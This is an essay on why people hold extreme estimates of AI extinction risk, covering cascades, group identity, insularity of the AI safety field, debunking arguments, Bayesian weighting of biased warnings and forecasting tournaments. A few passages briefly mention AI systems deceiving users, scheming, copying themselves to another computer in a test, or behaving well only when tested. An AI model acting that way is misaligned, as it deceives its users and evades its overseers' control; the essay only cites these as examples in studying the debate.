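*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that many people can agree on the basis of very little evidence, even when everyone reasons rationally. In its model, people decide one after another, and each person sees what earlier people chose but not their evidence. Once a few early choices agree, it becomes rational for later people to copy them and ignore their own evidence. Their choices then reveal nothing about that evidence, so a long line of people can agree because of what the first two happened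 to see.

Anderson and Holt (1997) produced such cascades with students who had to guess which of two urns an experimenter was drawing balls from. Cascades formed in about three-quarters of the rounds in which they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. But Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type and found that participants tended to stick to their own evidence even when they would have earned more by following others.

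People who work on AI safety share many sources. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that many of the field's prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings led them to join it. When ten such researchers say they are worried, their opinions may amount to fewer than ten independent judgements, but they would still amount to more than one if each researcher had checked the arguments and rejected those that seemed weak.

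A dispute about the February 2026 questionnaire for AI safety leaders raises the same issue on a smaller scale. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* suspected that memos circulated by the meeting's organisers had influenced the answers. Someone replied that many respondents had probably completed the questionnaire before reading the memos, and had been thinking about the questions for much longer. Knowing when each person answered could settle whether the memos mattered, but not how many respondents had formed their views from the same books years earlier.

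### Beliefs as badges of membership

A belief can become a mark of belonging, and giving it up then threatens a person's place in the group. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) called the resulting bias identity-protective cognition, and used it to explain why groups of Americans disagree about risks such as guns and pollution. One person's opinion has almost no effect on whether AI kills everyone, but it can affect her friendships immediately. She may therefore judge evidence against her group's view more harshly than evidence for it, without noticing.

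In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table described a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually interpreted it better, whatever their politics. When it described the effect of a gun ban on crime, people who were good with numbers did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. Intelligence may therefore make people better at defending what their group believes.

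Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object that studies of this type usually can't separate the effect of loyalty from that of prior belief. A person who already has good reasons to think that gun bans work should be suspicious of a table that suggests otherwise, and would look harder for a mistake in it. Similarly, an engineer who scrutinises every report of an AI system deceiving its users may be protecting her identity as a builder, or she may have seen several earlier reports turn out to be wrong.

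Transformer reports that in effective altruist and rationalist circles, some researchers only live with, date and talk online to each other. If one of them came to think the danger was imaginary, they could lose their career, their home and most of their friends. But this better explains why someone wouldn't lower their estimate of the risk from 60% to zero than why they would raise it from 60% to 99%, since a person at 60% is already a full member of the group. To explain near-certainty, a critic would have to show that the group rewards higher estimates as well as basic agreement.

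### Studies of the AI safety community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed study of how the AI safety field passes on its ideas. They examined the field's published material in four areas: forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed says on the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team began in 2022 by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund.

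Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* describes typical recruits to AI safety. Many have studied computer science, mathematics or physics, and they read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They publish on forums without peer review and build quickly on each other's posts because they think the matter is urgent. The areas that Ahmed and colleagues examined can reinforce one another. For example, a student might decide to change career after reading a forecast on a forum, join a research programme that a careers adviser recommends, and cite the forecast in his first paper.

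This research shows how ideas circulate, but not whether circulation raises anyone's p(doom). The researchers did not compare the field with other academic communities in similar depth, and physicists also read the same textbooks and recruit each other's students. Starting from a list of grants may have made money look more central than starting from a list of papers would have. Ahmed criticizes the field as well as studying it, and in the interview she calls the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. Her opinion doesn't invalidate the observations, but someone sympathetic to the field might have described the same forums as open and quick to correct mistakes.

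An article in Transformer makes a more sympathetic version of the criticism. It argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities by building their own institutions, but gave up some outside scrutiny in exchange. Coefficient Giving, a large donor with ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. The article quotes researchers who worry that a small, overlapping set of authors may read too much into apparent scheming by AI systems because they already expect it. They compare this to the study of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers overinterpreted the animals' signs.

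More peer review would give other specialists a chance to catch mistakes of this kind. But conference reviewers would rarely assess an author's p(doom), so peer review could improve the field's experiments without changing its members' opinion of the danger. A commenter on Transformer's site agreed that the field is insular, and added that researchers who mostly speak to each other have not learned to explain their work to outsiders. If so, some outsiders may give low estimates because they have never heard the arguments for worry in terms they could follow.

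*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. In more than 6,000 papers from the two fields, a high share of collaborations were between people in the same field. The links between the fields were fragile, because many of the shortest chains of co-authors connecting them ran through a few well-connected people.

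The share of collaborations that fall within one field needs to be compared with the share expected by chance. If the two fields were equally large and everyone chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would fall within one field. If one field had four times as many people as the other, 68% would. People also choose co-authors who use the same methods, and not all ethics researchers think extinction is unlikely, so separation between the fields is only indirect evidence about how people in either field form their estimates.

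To find out whether membership itself makes people more worried, we would want to track the same people's p(doom) from before they joined. The available surveys don't do this. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that engagement was by far the strongest predictor of which problems people wanted to prioritise in the 2024 survey of the movement. Highly engaged members gave AI risk a higher priority, while less engaged members emphasised climate change and global health more.

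Each of the mechanisms could produce this result. Engaged members may have heard more arguments, worried people may have become more engaged, and unworried people may have lost interest. The priority people give AI risk also differs from how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction could make it her top priority because so much is at stake, while someone who puts the chance at 50% might give it low priority because he thinks nothing can be done. Engagement also differs from time spent in the group, since a person can be highly engaged after six months or barely engaged after ten years.

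Engagement does not seem to produce uniform opinion either. Highly engaged members also gave animal welfare a higher priority, which has no obvious connection with fear of AI. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, every cause had some respondents who called it a top priority and others who said it should receive no resources. So much disagreement would be unlikely in a group that simply pushed its members towards one answer.

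An older survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), did ask about probabilities. It collected answers from 44 people working on AI risk, and staff at MIRI gave much higher estimates than the others. This shows that estimates cluster by organisation even within the field. MIRI has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, so people who already had very high estimates would naturally apply to work there. A commenter who kept a database of such figures noted that the survey's estimates were generally higher than those of the philosophers Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord, though the questions and time limits differed.

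### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Critics often say that people who expect AI to end the world resemble a religious sect. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied this resemblance by observing LessWrong and a conference of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome suffering and death. She found that predictions of AI catastrophe, much like older prophecies, contain fear, moral criticism of the present and calls to action.

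Singler's main example from LessWrong is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Some readers were badly frightened, Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, and several members compared it to threats of hell they had heard as children. The episode shows that people on a forum devoted to reasoning could feel something like religious dread. We can learn little from it about p(doom), because a person can expect AI to kill everyone and still find the Basilisk absurd. Singler found similar patterns in the transhumanists' hopes, so the comparison to religion also applies to people who expect AI to bring paradise with no serious danger.

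In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, suffering, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. Thelot finds the same stages in talk of superintelligence and concludes that the warnings matter less as a guide to policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

That conclusion doesn't follow. An epidemiologist's warning about a pandemic can have all six stages too: poor hygiene on farms, a forecast of disease, months of illness, a threat to millions, a vaccine and a healthier world. Her forecast rests on data about viruses, and the shape of the story doesn't affect whether it is correct. People might tell stories about danger and rescue in this form because religion taught them to, or because most serious dangers that people can do something about unfold that way. The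 fit is also imperfect, because Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, which leaves no chosen few to enjoy a utopia.

If religious feeling caused the high-risk view, we should expect to see more than a plot similar to the Book of Revelation. For example, people who hold the view might keep their estimates constant when evidence changes, or the view might be especially common among people who have lost a religion. Both patterns would be hard to measure, but we could find that either one is absent, whereas we could always find a loose resemblance to Revelation.

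*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, argues that before the First World War there was little popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation. It describes a succession of such fears since then, about bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. In each case, intellectuals described an extreme outcome that was possible in principle, and some then suggested that it might happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists repeated the vivid version without the caveats. The public lost interest after 20 or 30 years, usually even though no one had refuted the original argument.

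This is a good description of how a hedged estimate can become a confident one as it passes between people. It may also justify some initial scepticism, since many earlier predictions of this kind were wrong. But a list of past predictions could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. The list is more informative about lesser disasters, where the predictions have a mixed record. Landau-Taylor credits those who foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated its effects. Palladium itself says that we should judge each prediction on its technical merits, which the history of earlier predictions cannot establish.

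### Departments and companies that dismiss the danger

Machine-learning departments have also recruited people who share an opinion and discouraged disagreement. Transformer quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until recently most academics regarded research on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student in such a department who took the danger seriously could keep quiet, change the subject or leave. If she left for a non-profit in Berkeley, the department's average estimate of the risk would fall and the non-profit's might rise, which could move the two groups further apart.

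Her former classmates might then count one opinion several times. Suppose four professors dismiss the risk of extinction, and all of them formed this view from the same talk in 2015. A student who counts these as four expert opinions has only one, and it predates the systems he is working on. He can't discover this by asking more professors in the same department.

Companies can select arguments more directly, because they control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are recollections from former staff, one of whom spoke anonymously. But if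 they are accurate, the company's papers give outsiders too positive a view of AI, even if every paper is correct.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, introducing the journal issue that published Ahmed and colleagues' study, argue more broadly that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer-science publications (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). Their main concern is criticism of the industry's power. The same pressure could suppress a paper on extinction, but several AI companies have themselves warned of extinction, so the pressure can't be equally strong everywhere.

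Departures from a company can make its remaining staff look calmer and its former staff look more alarmed. In a hypothetical laboratory where 90 people put the risk at 5% and ten put it at 50%, the mean estimate is 9.5%. If five of the worried ones resign, the mean among those who remain falls to 7.4%, and all five former employees tell journalists the risk is 50%. A reader who hears only from people who resigned from a laboratory, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, will overestimate how worried its staff are, while a survey of current staff alone will miss the people who were worried enough to leave.

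## When the cause of a belief counts against it

A critic might show that a programmer's friends, and not the evidence, drove his p(doom) up to 90%. The critic still has to explain what is wrong with the belief. The usual next step is a debunking argument, which infers that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. Applied to the programmer, it runs as follows:

1. The wish for his friends' admiration causes the programmer to believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone.
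2. This wish would have led him to the belief whether or not it was true.
3. A belief that someone holds for such a cause is unjustified.
4. Therefore, the programmer's belief is unjustified.

"Unjustified" means only that he lacks good reason to hold the belief. It may still be true, as Alexander warned about the opinions in his triads. The argument is just as strong against an engineer who is certain that the risk is zero because her colleagues laugh at the subject.

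### Explaining an error before showing that there is one

The writer C. S. Lewis complained in a 1941 essay that people often explain an opponent's mistake without first showing that he has made one. He imagines a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking will learn nothing about the balance by studying the man's psychology. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, Lewis says the only way to find out is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, the man's wishes may then explain the error.

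Lewis named the opposite habit Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver hears his mother tell his father that he believes a theorem about triangles only because he is a man. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a later part of the essay, where Lewis points out that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Bulverists claim to have reasons for their own beliefs but treat their opponents' beliefs as merely caused.

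Bulverism is closely related to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a belief is false or unjustified merely from its accidental origin. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) observes that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because she exists, has the concepts of Paris and France, and learned the fact from someone. None of this seems to stop her from knowing it.

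Lewis's advice is harder to follow for AI risk, because nobody can calculate p(doom) the way they can calculate a bank balance. His advice is also too strict for people who have to rely on someone else's word. A juror who can't follow the chemistry in a forensic report is right to ask whether the prosecution pays the chemist a bonus for each conviction. The answer affects how far she should trust the report, even though it doesn't show whether the report is correct.

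### Did the motive cause the belief?

A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of his belief that a friend's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that its name is Owen.

A motive can also lead someone to good reasons. The programmer may have read the arguments about AI to impress his friends, but believe the conclusion because he found the arguments convincing. A student who takes chemistry to please her parents can still know that water contains hydrogen. The critic therefore needs to know why the programmer is still at 90%, and whether he would stay there if his friends lost interest in AI.

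Critics often infer a motive from the fact that someone benefits, although even Ng concedes that an individual's motives are hard to guess. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a common argument of this type, that talk of extinction serves technology companies and distracts people from present harms. One premise is that such talk increases investment in AI. The paper cites figures showing that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but finds no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made more people worry.

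Swoboda and colleagues also question the claim that company executives dominate the discussion. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists, many of whom don't share the executives' financial interests. Even a clear benefit would be weak evidence of a motive. Forecasts of rain benefit umbrella sellers, for example, but meteorologists don't make them for that reason.

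### Would the motive have produced the belief anyway?

Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. The debunker claims that the programmer's belief is insensitive, since his friends would admire him for a high estimate even if AI were harmless. Srinivasan explains why many philosophers deny that knowledge requires sensitivity. If you were a brain without hands, kept in a vat while a machine fed you false experiences, you would still believe that you weren't. Your belief that you are not such a brain is therefore insensitive. If knowledge required sensitivity, you wouldn't know that you are not such a brain, and arguably you wouldn't know that you have hands either.

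She also discusses a version of the argument in which a belief is unjustified if we can explain why someone holds it without mentioning that it is true. Her belief that there is a computer in front of her seems to pass this test, because a full explanation of it would include the computer. A forecast can't pass in the same way, because neither human extinction nor human survival in 2060 could cause anyone to expect it in 2026. But tomorrow's rain doesn't cause today's weather forecast either, and we still trust meteorologists because their forecasts depend on present conditions that help cause the rain.

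So a critic should ask whether an estimate of AI risk responds to present facts that bear on the outcome, such as how AI systems behave in tests and how well engineers can correct them. The programmer might enjoy his friends' admiration but still lower his estimate to 40% if a better method of control appeared. His belief would then partly respond to evidence, and a critic would overstate the case by claiming that he would have held it whatever the evidence.

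### Does such a cause make a belief unjustified?

In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when discovering such an influence on a belief should change someone's mind. She defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as one that has affected the belief but does not bear on whether it is true.

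Such influences are so common that if they always made beliefs unjustified, hardly any belief would be justified. But they are not always harmless. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good evidence can simply count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to see it correctly. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even overwhelming signs of error. If you learned that you had been hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on where the capital is.

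She describes an imaginary experiment to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Participants watch a short video and then read data suggesting that pets relieve suffering in chronically ill old people. One participant finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The researchers then tell everyone that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues, which led all of that half to read the data in a particular way. There is a 50% chance that this participant's reading of the data is the result of the cues. She can't dismiss that possibility by reasoning that pet therapy works and that she must therefore have seen the other video. One of the researchers might in theory have seen hidden cues somewhere too, but has no evidence of it and no need to worry.

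Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they can independently show that they are reliable. Nobody can show this after setting aside all their beliefs, so the rule would lead to doubt about nearly everything.

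On this view, learning that people in general care about status gives a LessWrong member no special reason to change her estimate of AI risk. But if she learned that members' anonymous estimates averaged 20% and their signed ones 40%, she would have some evidence that the wish for approval had raised her own estimate, especially if she had formed it by reading signed posts. Neither she nor a critic could rely on their own view of whether the danger is real to decide whether she is biased.

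How she should adjust her estimate depends on what she knows about the influence. If she wanted approval on a forum where most people are worried, that probably pushed her estimate up, so she should lower it. Contrarianism is harder to correct for, because it could have lowered her estimate in reaction to frightened relatives or raised it in reaction to complacent colleagues. If she doesn't know which, she has no reason to adjust it in either direction, though she may have reason to be less certain.

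Vavova argues that people can violate their own standards even if the same evidence can rationally support different conclusions. Estimates of 5% and 50% could then both be rational, but a researcher who values consistency and accepts weak arguments only when they please his friends is still making a mistake, even if another researcher could rationally reach the same estimate. She also rejects White's suggestion that such influences matter only because they reveal disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but learning about the brainwashing should still make them doubt the belief.

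Evidence that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief can be too weak to justify abandoning the belief but strong enough to cause concern. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these grey cases and argues that they are a reason to inquire further. Most of the evidence about motives for extreme views of AI risk is probably of this type. A researcher who discovers that all her close friends share her estimate of the risk could keep it for now and ask a well-informed person who disagrees to criticise her reasoning.

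### How much a motive weakens a warning

People get many of their beliefs about AI risk from other people's testimony. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" for the common practice of rejecting what someone reports by attributing a bias to them. Probability theory shows how much such a rejection should change a listener's mind.

A hypothetical speaker warns of catastrophe with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it is not. The warning is therefore 4 times as probable if the risk is real (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4), and this number is called the likelihood ratio. A listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is real has odds of 1 to 9. The warning multiplies these odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

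Now suppose half of such speakers would warn whether or not the risk is real, because warnings win them admiration. The probability of a warning is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the listener's estimate rises only to about 14%.

| Share who would warn regardless | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
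|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 31% |
| One in ten | 0.82 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 25% |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 14% |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

If every such speaker would warn whether or not AI is dangerous, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, and the listener stays at 10%. A critic who wants to bring her below 10% needs an argument that AI is safe, or a reason to think her starting estimate was too high. It might have been, for example, if it rested on earlier warnings from the same kind of speaker.

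The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of danger, and a speaker has an 80% chance of saying there is no danger if there is none and a 20% chance of saying so if there is some. Hearing him say it lowers her estimate to 2.7%. If she then learns that he would have said it regardless, she should return to 10%. Learning that he owns shares in an AI company gives her no reason to go above 10%.

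A motive to warn doesn't weaken a statement that goes against it. Suppose half of speakers would warn regardless, and the other half warn 80% of the time if the risk is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that a speaker doesn't warn is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the risk is real and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it isn't. Hearing no warning cuts the odds that the risk is real by a factor of four, the same as if nobody had the motive. A researcher whose donors fear extinction is therefore especially worth hearing when she says the danger is small, provided she has no other reason to say so.

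### When the listener can check the argument

These calculations assume that the listener knows only what the speaker concluded. The speaker's motive matters less once the listener can examine his reasons. An executive who profits from alarm might show her a test in which an AI system copied itself to another computer. If she repeats the test and gets the same result, she no longer needs to trust him about what happened.

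Swoboda and colleagues' paper is another example. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so readers might reasonably take more care over the paper. But his employer has no bearing on whether ChatGPT explains the investment figures better than warnings of extinction do, and readers can look up the figures and judge that for themselves.

The LessWrong post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* imagines a sceptic, Bob, listening to Alice, who believes AI is dangerous. Alice may gain status or donations if she convinces Bob, even if AI is not very dangerous, so the post advises him to discount her arguments somewhat. It adds that an unsatisfying argument from her could be evidence against the risk.

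The cause of Alice's belief can count against it if Bob expected her to have a better argument. Suppose that someone as motivated as Alice would find a strong argument with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.4 if it isn't. A weak argument then has probability 0.2 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it isn't, so hearing one should lower Bob's probability that the risk is real from 10% to 3.6%. But Bob can't make this judgement from Alice's motive alone, because he also has to assess the argument itself.

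A commenter replied that such considerations help in deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but that the technical arguments should mostly "screen off" the rest. Once Bob knows how good Alice's argument is, her motive should add little. The commenter said "mostly" because checking is imperfect. If an argument has ten steps and Bob has a 95% chance of judging each one correctly, he has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of judging them all correctly. Alice's motive makes any errors he misses more likely to favour her conclusion.

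Motives also matter more when an argument rests on judgement. Nobody can yet calculate how likely engineers are to notice an AI system that behaves well only during tests. An experienced researcher may have an informed impression that she can't fully put into words, and a listener who relies on it is again relying on her testimony. The same applies to an experienced engineer who feels sure that his team would notice.

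The post's author also discussed how far to trust a theory that seems convincing. In his opinion, Yudkowsky's model of AI progress implies a risk of about 99%, but theories often fail in unexpected ways. He guessed a 20% chance that the model was right and a 40% chance that it was wrong but catastrophe would happen for another reason, for a total risk of about 60%. Another commenter objected that, within Yudkowsky's framework, mistakes about how intelligence works are unlikely to make the problem easier.

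A similar allowance for error raises very low estimates. Suppose someone's theory implies a risk of 0.1%, but they give the theory only an 80% chance of being right and would estimate 10% if it were wrong. Their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2%. Both corrections concern the reliability of theories and require no guess about anyone's motives.

### When both sides have motives

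Critics can find motives for both extremes, but the accusations cancel out only if the motives are equally strong. Suppose the listener hears one speaker warn her and another reassure her, each with the probabilities given above, and neither speaker has influenced the other. If half of each kind of speaker would have said the same thing regardless, the warning multiplies her odds by 1.5 and the reassurance divides them by 1.5, so she stays at 10%.

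If only a fifth of the people who warn would do so regardless, compared with four-fifths of those who reassure, she should end up at about 18%, or at about 5% if the proportions are reversed. So a defender of either view who points out that the other side has motives too also needs evidence about how much difference those motives make.

Vavova makes the same point with a variation on Cohen's case. If Harvard's leading philosopher were extremely charismatic and Oxford's were a bore, Harvard students would be more likely to adopt their teacher's opinions uncritically. Cohen could then keep his belief with a clearer conscience, because his evidence about the two teachers' influence would not depend on which of them was right about the distinction.

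People on both sides of the AI debate often assume the answer to the disputed question when they explain their opponents' beliefs. A critic may call worried researchers biased on the grounds that their conclusion is absurd, or a worried researcher may say that only self-deception could explain such calm about an obvious danger. The post about Bob and Alice mentions people who argue that AI progress is bad by pointing out how "insane" its most enthusiastic supporters are. One commenter on *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* described friends who accept, after long conversations, that AI is potentially dangerous but feel that it will never affect them personally. Their feeling might be wishful thinking, or it might be a reasonable response to the many failed predictions of doom that they mention.

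### Turning the argument on the critic

A critic who explains other people's beliefs by their motives has motives too. A columnist may win his readers' approval by mocking the vanity of people who fear AI, whether or not they are vain. If a belief is unjustified whenever a motive would have produced it regardless of its truth, his belief that they are vain is unjustified too.

Srinivasan finds a similar difficulty in philosophy. Some sceptics argue that we should distrust philosophical judgements because they depend on culture and education. But their argument needs premises about knowledge, such as the claim that knowledge requires sensitivity, and philosophers disagree about these. One study she cites suggests that Westerners are more likely than South Asians to accept traditional arguments about brains in vats. If dependence on culture discredits a judgement, it may also discredit the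 sceptics' own premises.

She does not think this makes the sceptics' conclusion false. The sceptics may have shown that people who accept those premises have a problem by their own standards. Similarly, the columnist's vanity doesn't prove that the people he mocks are free of it, and they can't answer his evidence just by pointing to his readership.

The columnist can avoid the difficulty by replacing the general premise with a narrower claim. He could publish dated records showing that one programmer's estimate followed his friends' praise rather than the news. Readers could check the records without trusting the columnist, and the conclusion would apply only to that programmer. In a later paper, *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) also argues that using the origins of beliefs to undermine their justification is less promising than it first seems.

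### Valentine's "Consider Chilling Out in 2028"

In a 2025 LessWrong essay, *Consider Chilling Out in 2028*, the forum member Valentine proposed psychological causes for the high-risk view without claiming to refute the arguments for it. He asked readers to suppose that many very smart people carry trauma from before they could speak. Such people might express an old fear as a fear of AI, and choose what to say for its effect rather than its truth. He advised people focused on doom to reconsider if the world in 2028 still feels much as it did when he wrote.

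In the discussion below the essay, Valentine claimed that harmful psychological influences were affecting the debate and that such influences make it harder to tell what is real. He thought there was a small chance that AI risk is entirely projection, which means mistaking one's own feelings for facts about the world. His main concern was that ideas of doom spread easily and that this had raised people's estimates of the risk. He also feared that concentrating on catastrophe could make it more likely, just as someone trying hard not to hit a tree may steer into it.

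One commenter found it implausible that childhood trauma had distorted many accomplished researchers' judgement about AI but not about subjects on which others could check their results. This is a good objection to trauma as a general explanation, since Valentine would need to show why it affects one subject in particular. He could reply that experiments and deadlines help researchers correct their mistakes on most subjects, while they have no comparable way to correct a forecast of extinction, but unchecked feelings could also make such a forecast too low.

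Another commenter doubted the trauma theory but offered a version of the argument they thought was better. Ideas about total doom or salvation attract attention because so much is at stake, and people find it hard to feel the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and no chance. This could explain why many people take a small risk seriously, though it doesn't obviously explain why anyone would put it at 99%. The commenter also mentioned the suggestion that believing the world is doomed gives people an excuse not to clean their rooms or deal with other everyday problems.

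The first commenter accepted that such motives might draw some individuals to AI safety, but doubted that they explained why the field exists. He thought the debate already contained too much psychology. Valentine answered that he heard almost nothing except technical argument. Both may have been right about what they had read, since people who follow different parts of the debate can get opposite impressions of it.

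Valentine also claimed that nobody can know how inflated the estimates are until they have seriously looked for psychological influences. This is reasonable as advice to investigate. If it means that worried people must prove themselves free of such influences before trusting their judgement, it resembles the stricter rule Vavova rejects, and people who feel calm about AI would have to pass the same test. Valentine raised the possibility of error but did not measure how common such trauma is or whether people who have it give higher estimates than those who don't.

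The commenter who improved Valentine's argument recommended doing as much empirical research as possible and having a social life outside the group working on AI risk. A worried researcher could follow both suggestions without first lowering her estimate of the risk, and a sceptic whose friends all build AI systems could follow them too.

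## What surveys and structured debates show about the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and asked them to persuade each other. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started. Status or loyalty could explain this, but so could sincere differences in assumptions. Evidence about which explanation fits better comes from both projects, along with a survey of AI experts and an analysis of podcast interviews, although none of the four was designed to measure motives.

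### Two long arguments

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's predictions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI.

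Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

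A status motive and sincere belief both predict extreme long-range forecasts alongside ordinary short-range ones. Someone who exaggerates to impress an audience would do so mainly where nobody can check, and someone who sincerely thinks the danger will come from machines far more capable than today's has little reason to expect a catastrophe within three years. The overestimates of other people's forecasts count against contrarianism, as similar overestimates did among conspiracy believers. They fit better with a group whose members mostly hear from each other. The tournament did not vary who would see a forecast, so it could not show whether an audience influenced anyone.

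The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with closer supervision and fewer people, recruiting 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to give estimates above 10%. The team began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project. Rosenberg and colleagues published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

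Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. During these calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

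The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
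| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The median concerned participant's odds were about 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 208 times at the end. If everyone had trusted the two groups equally and met halfway in ratio terms, they would have agreed on a probability of about 1.8%.

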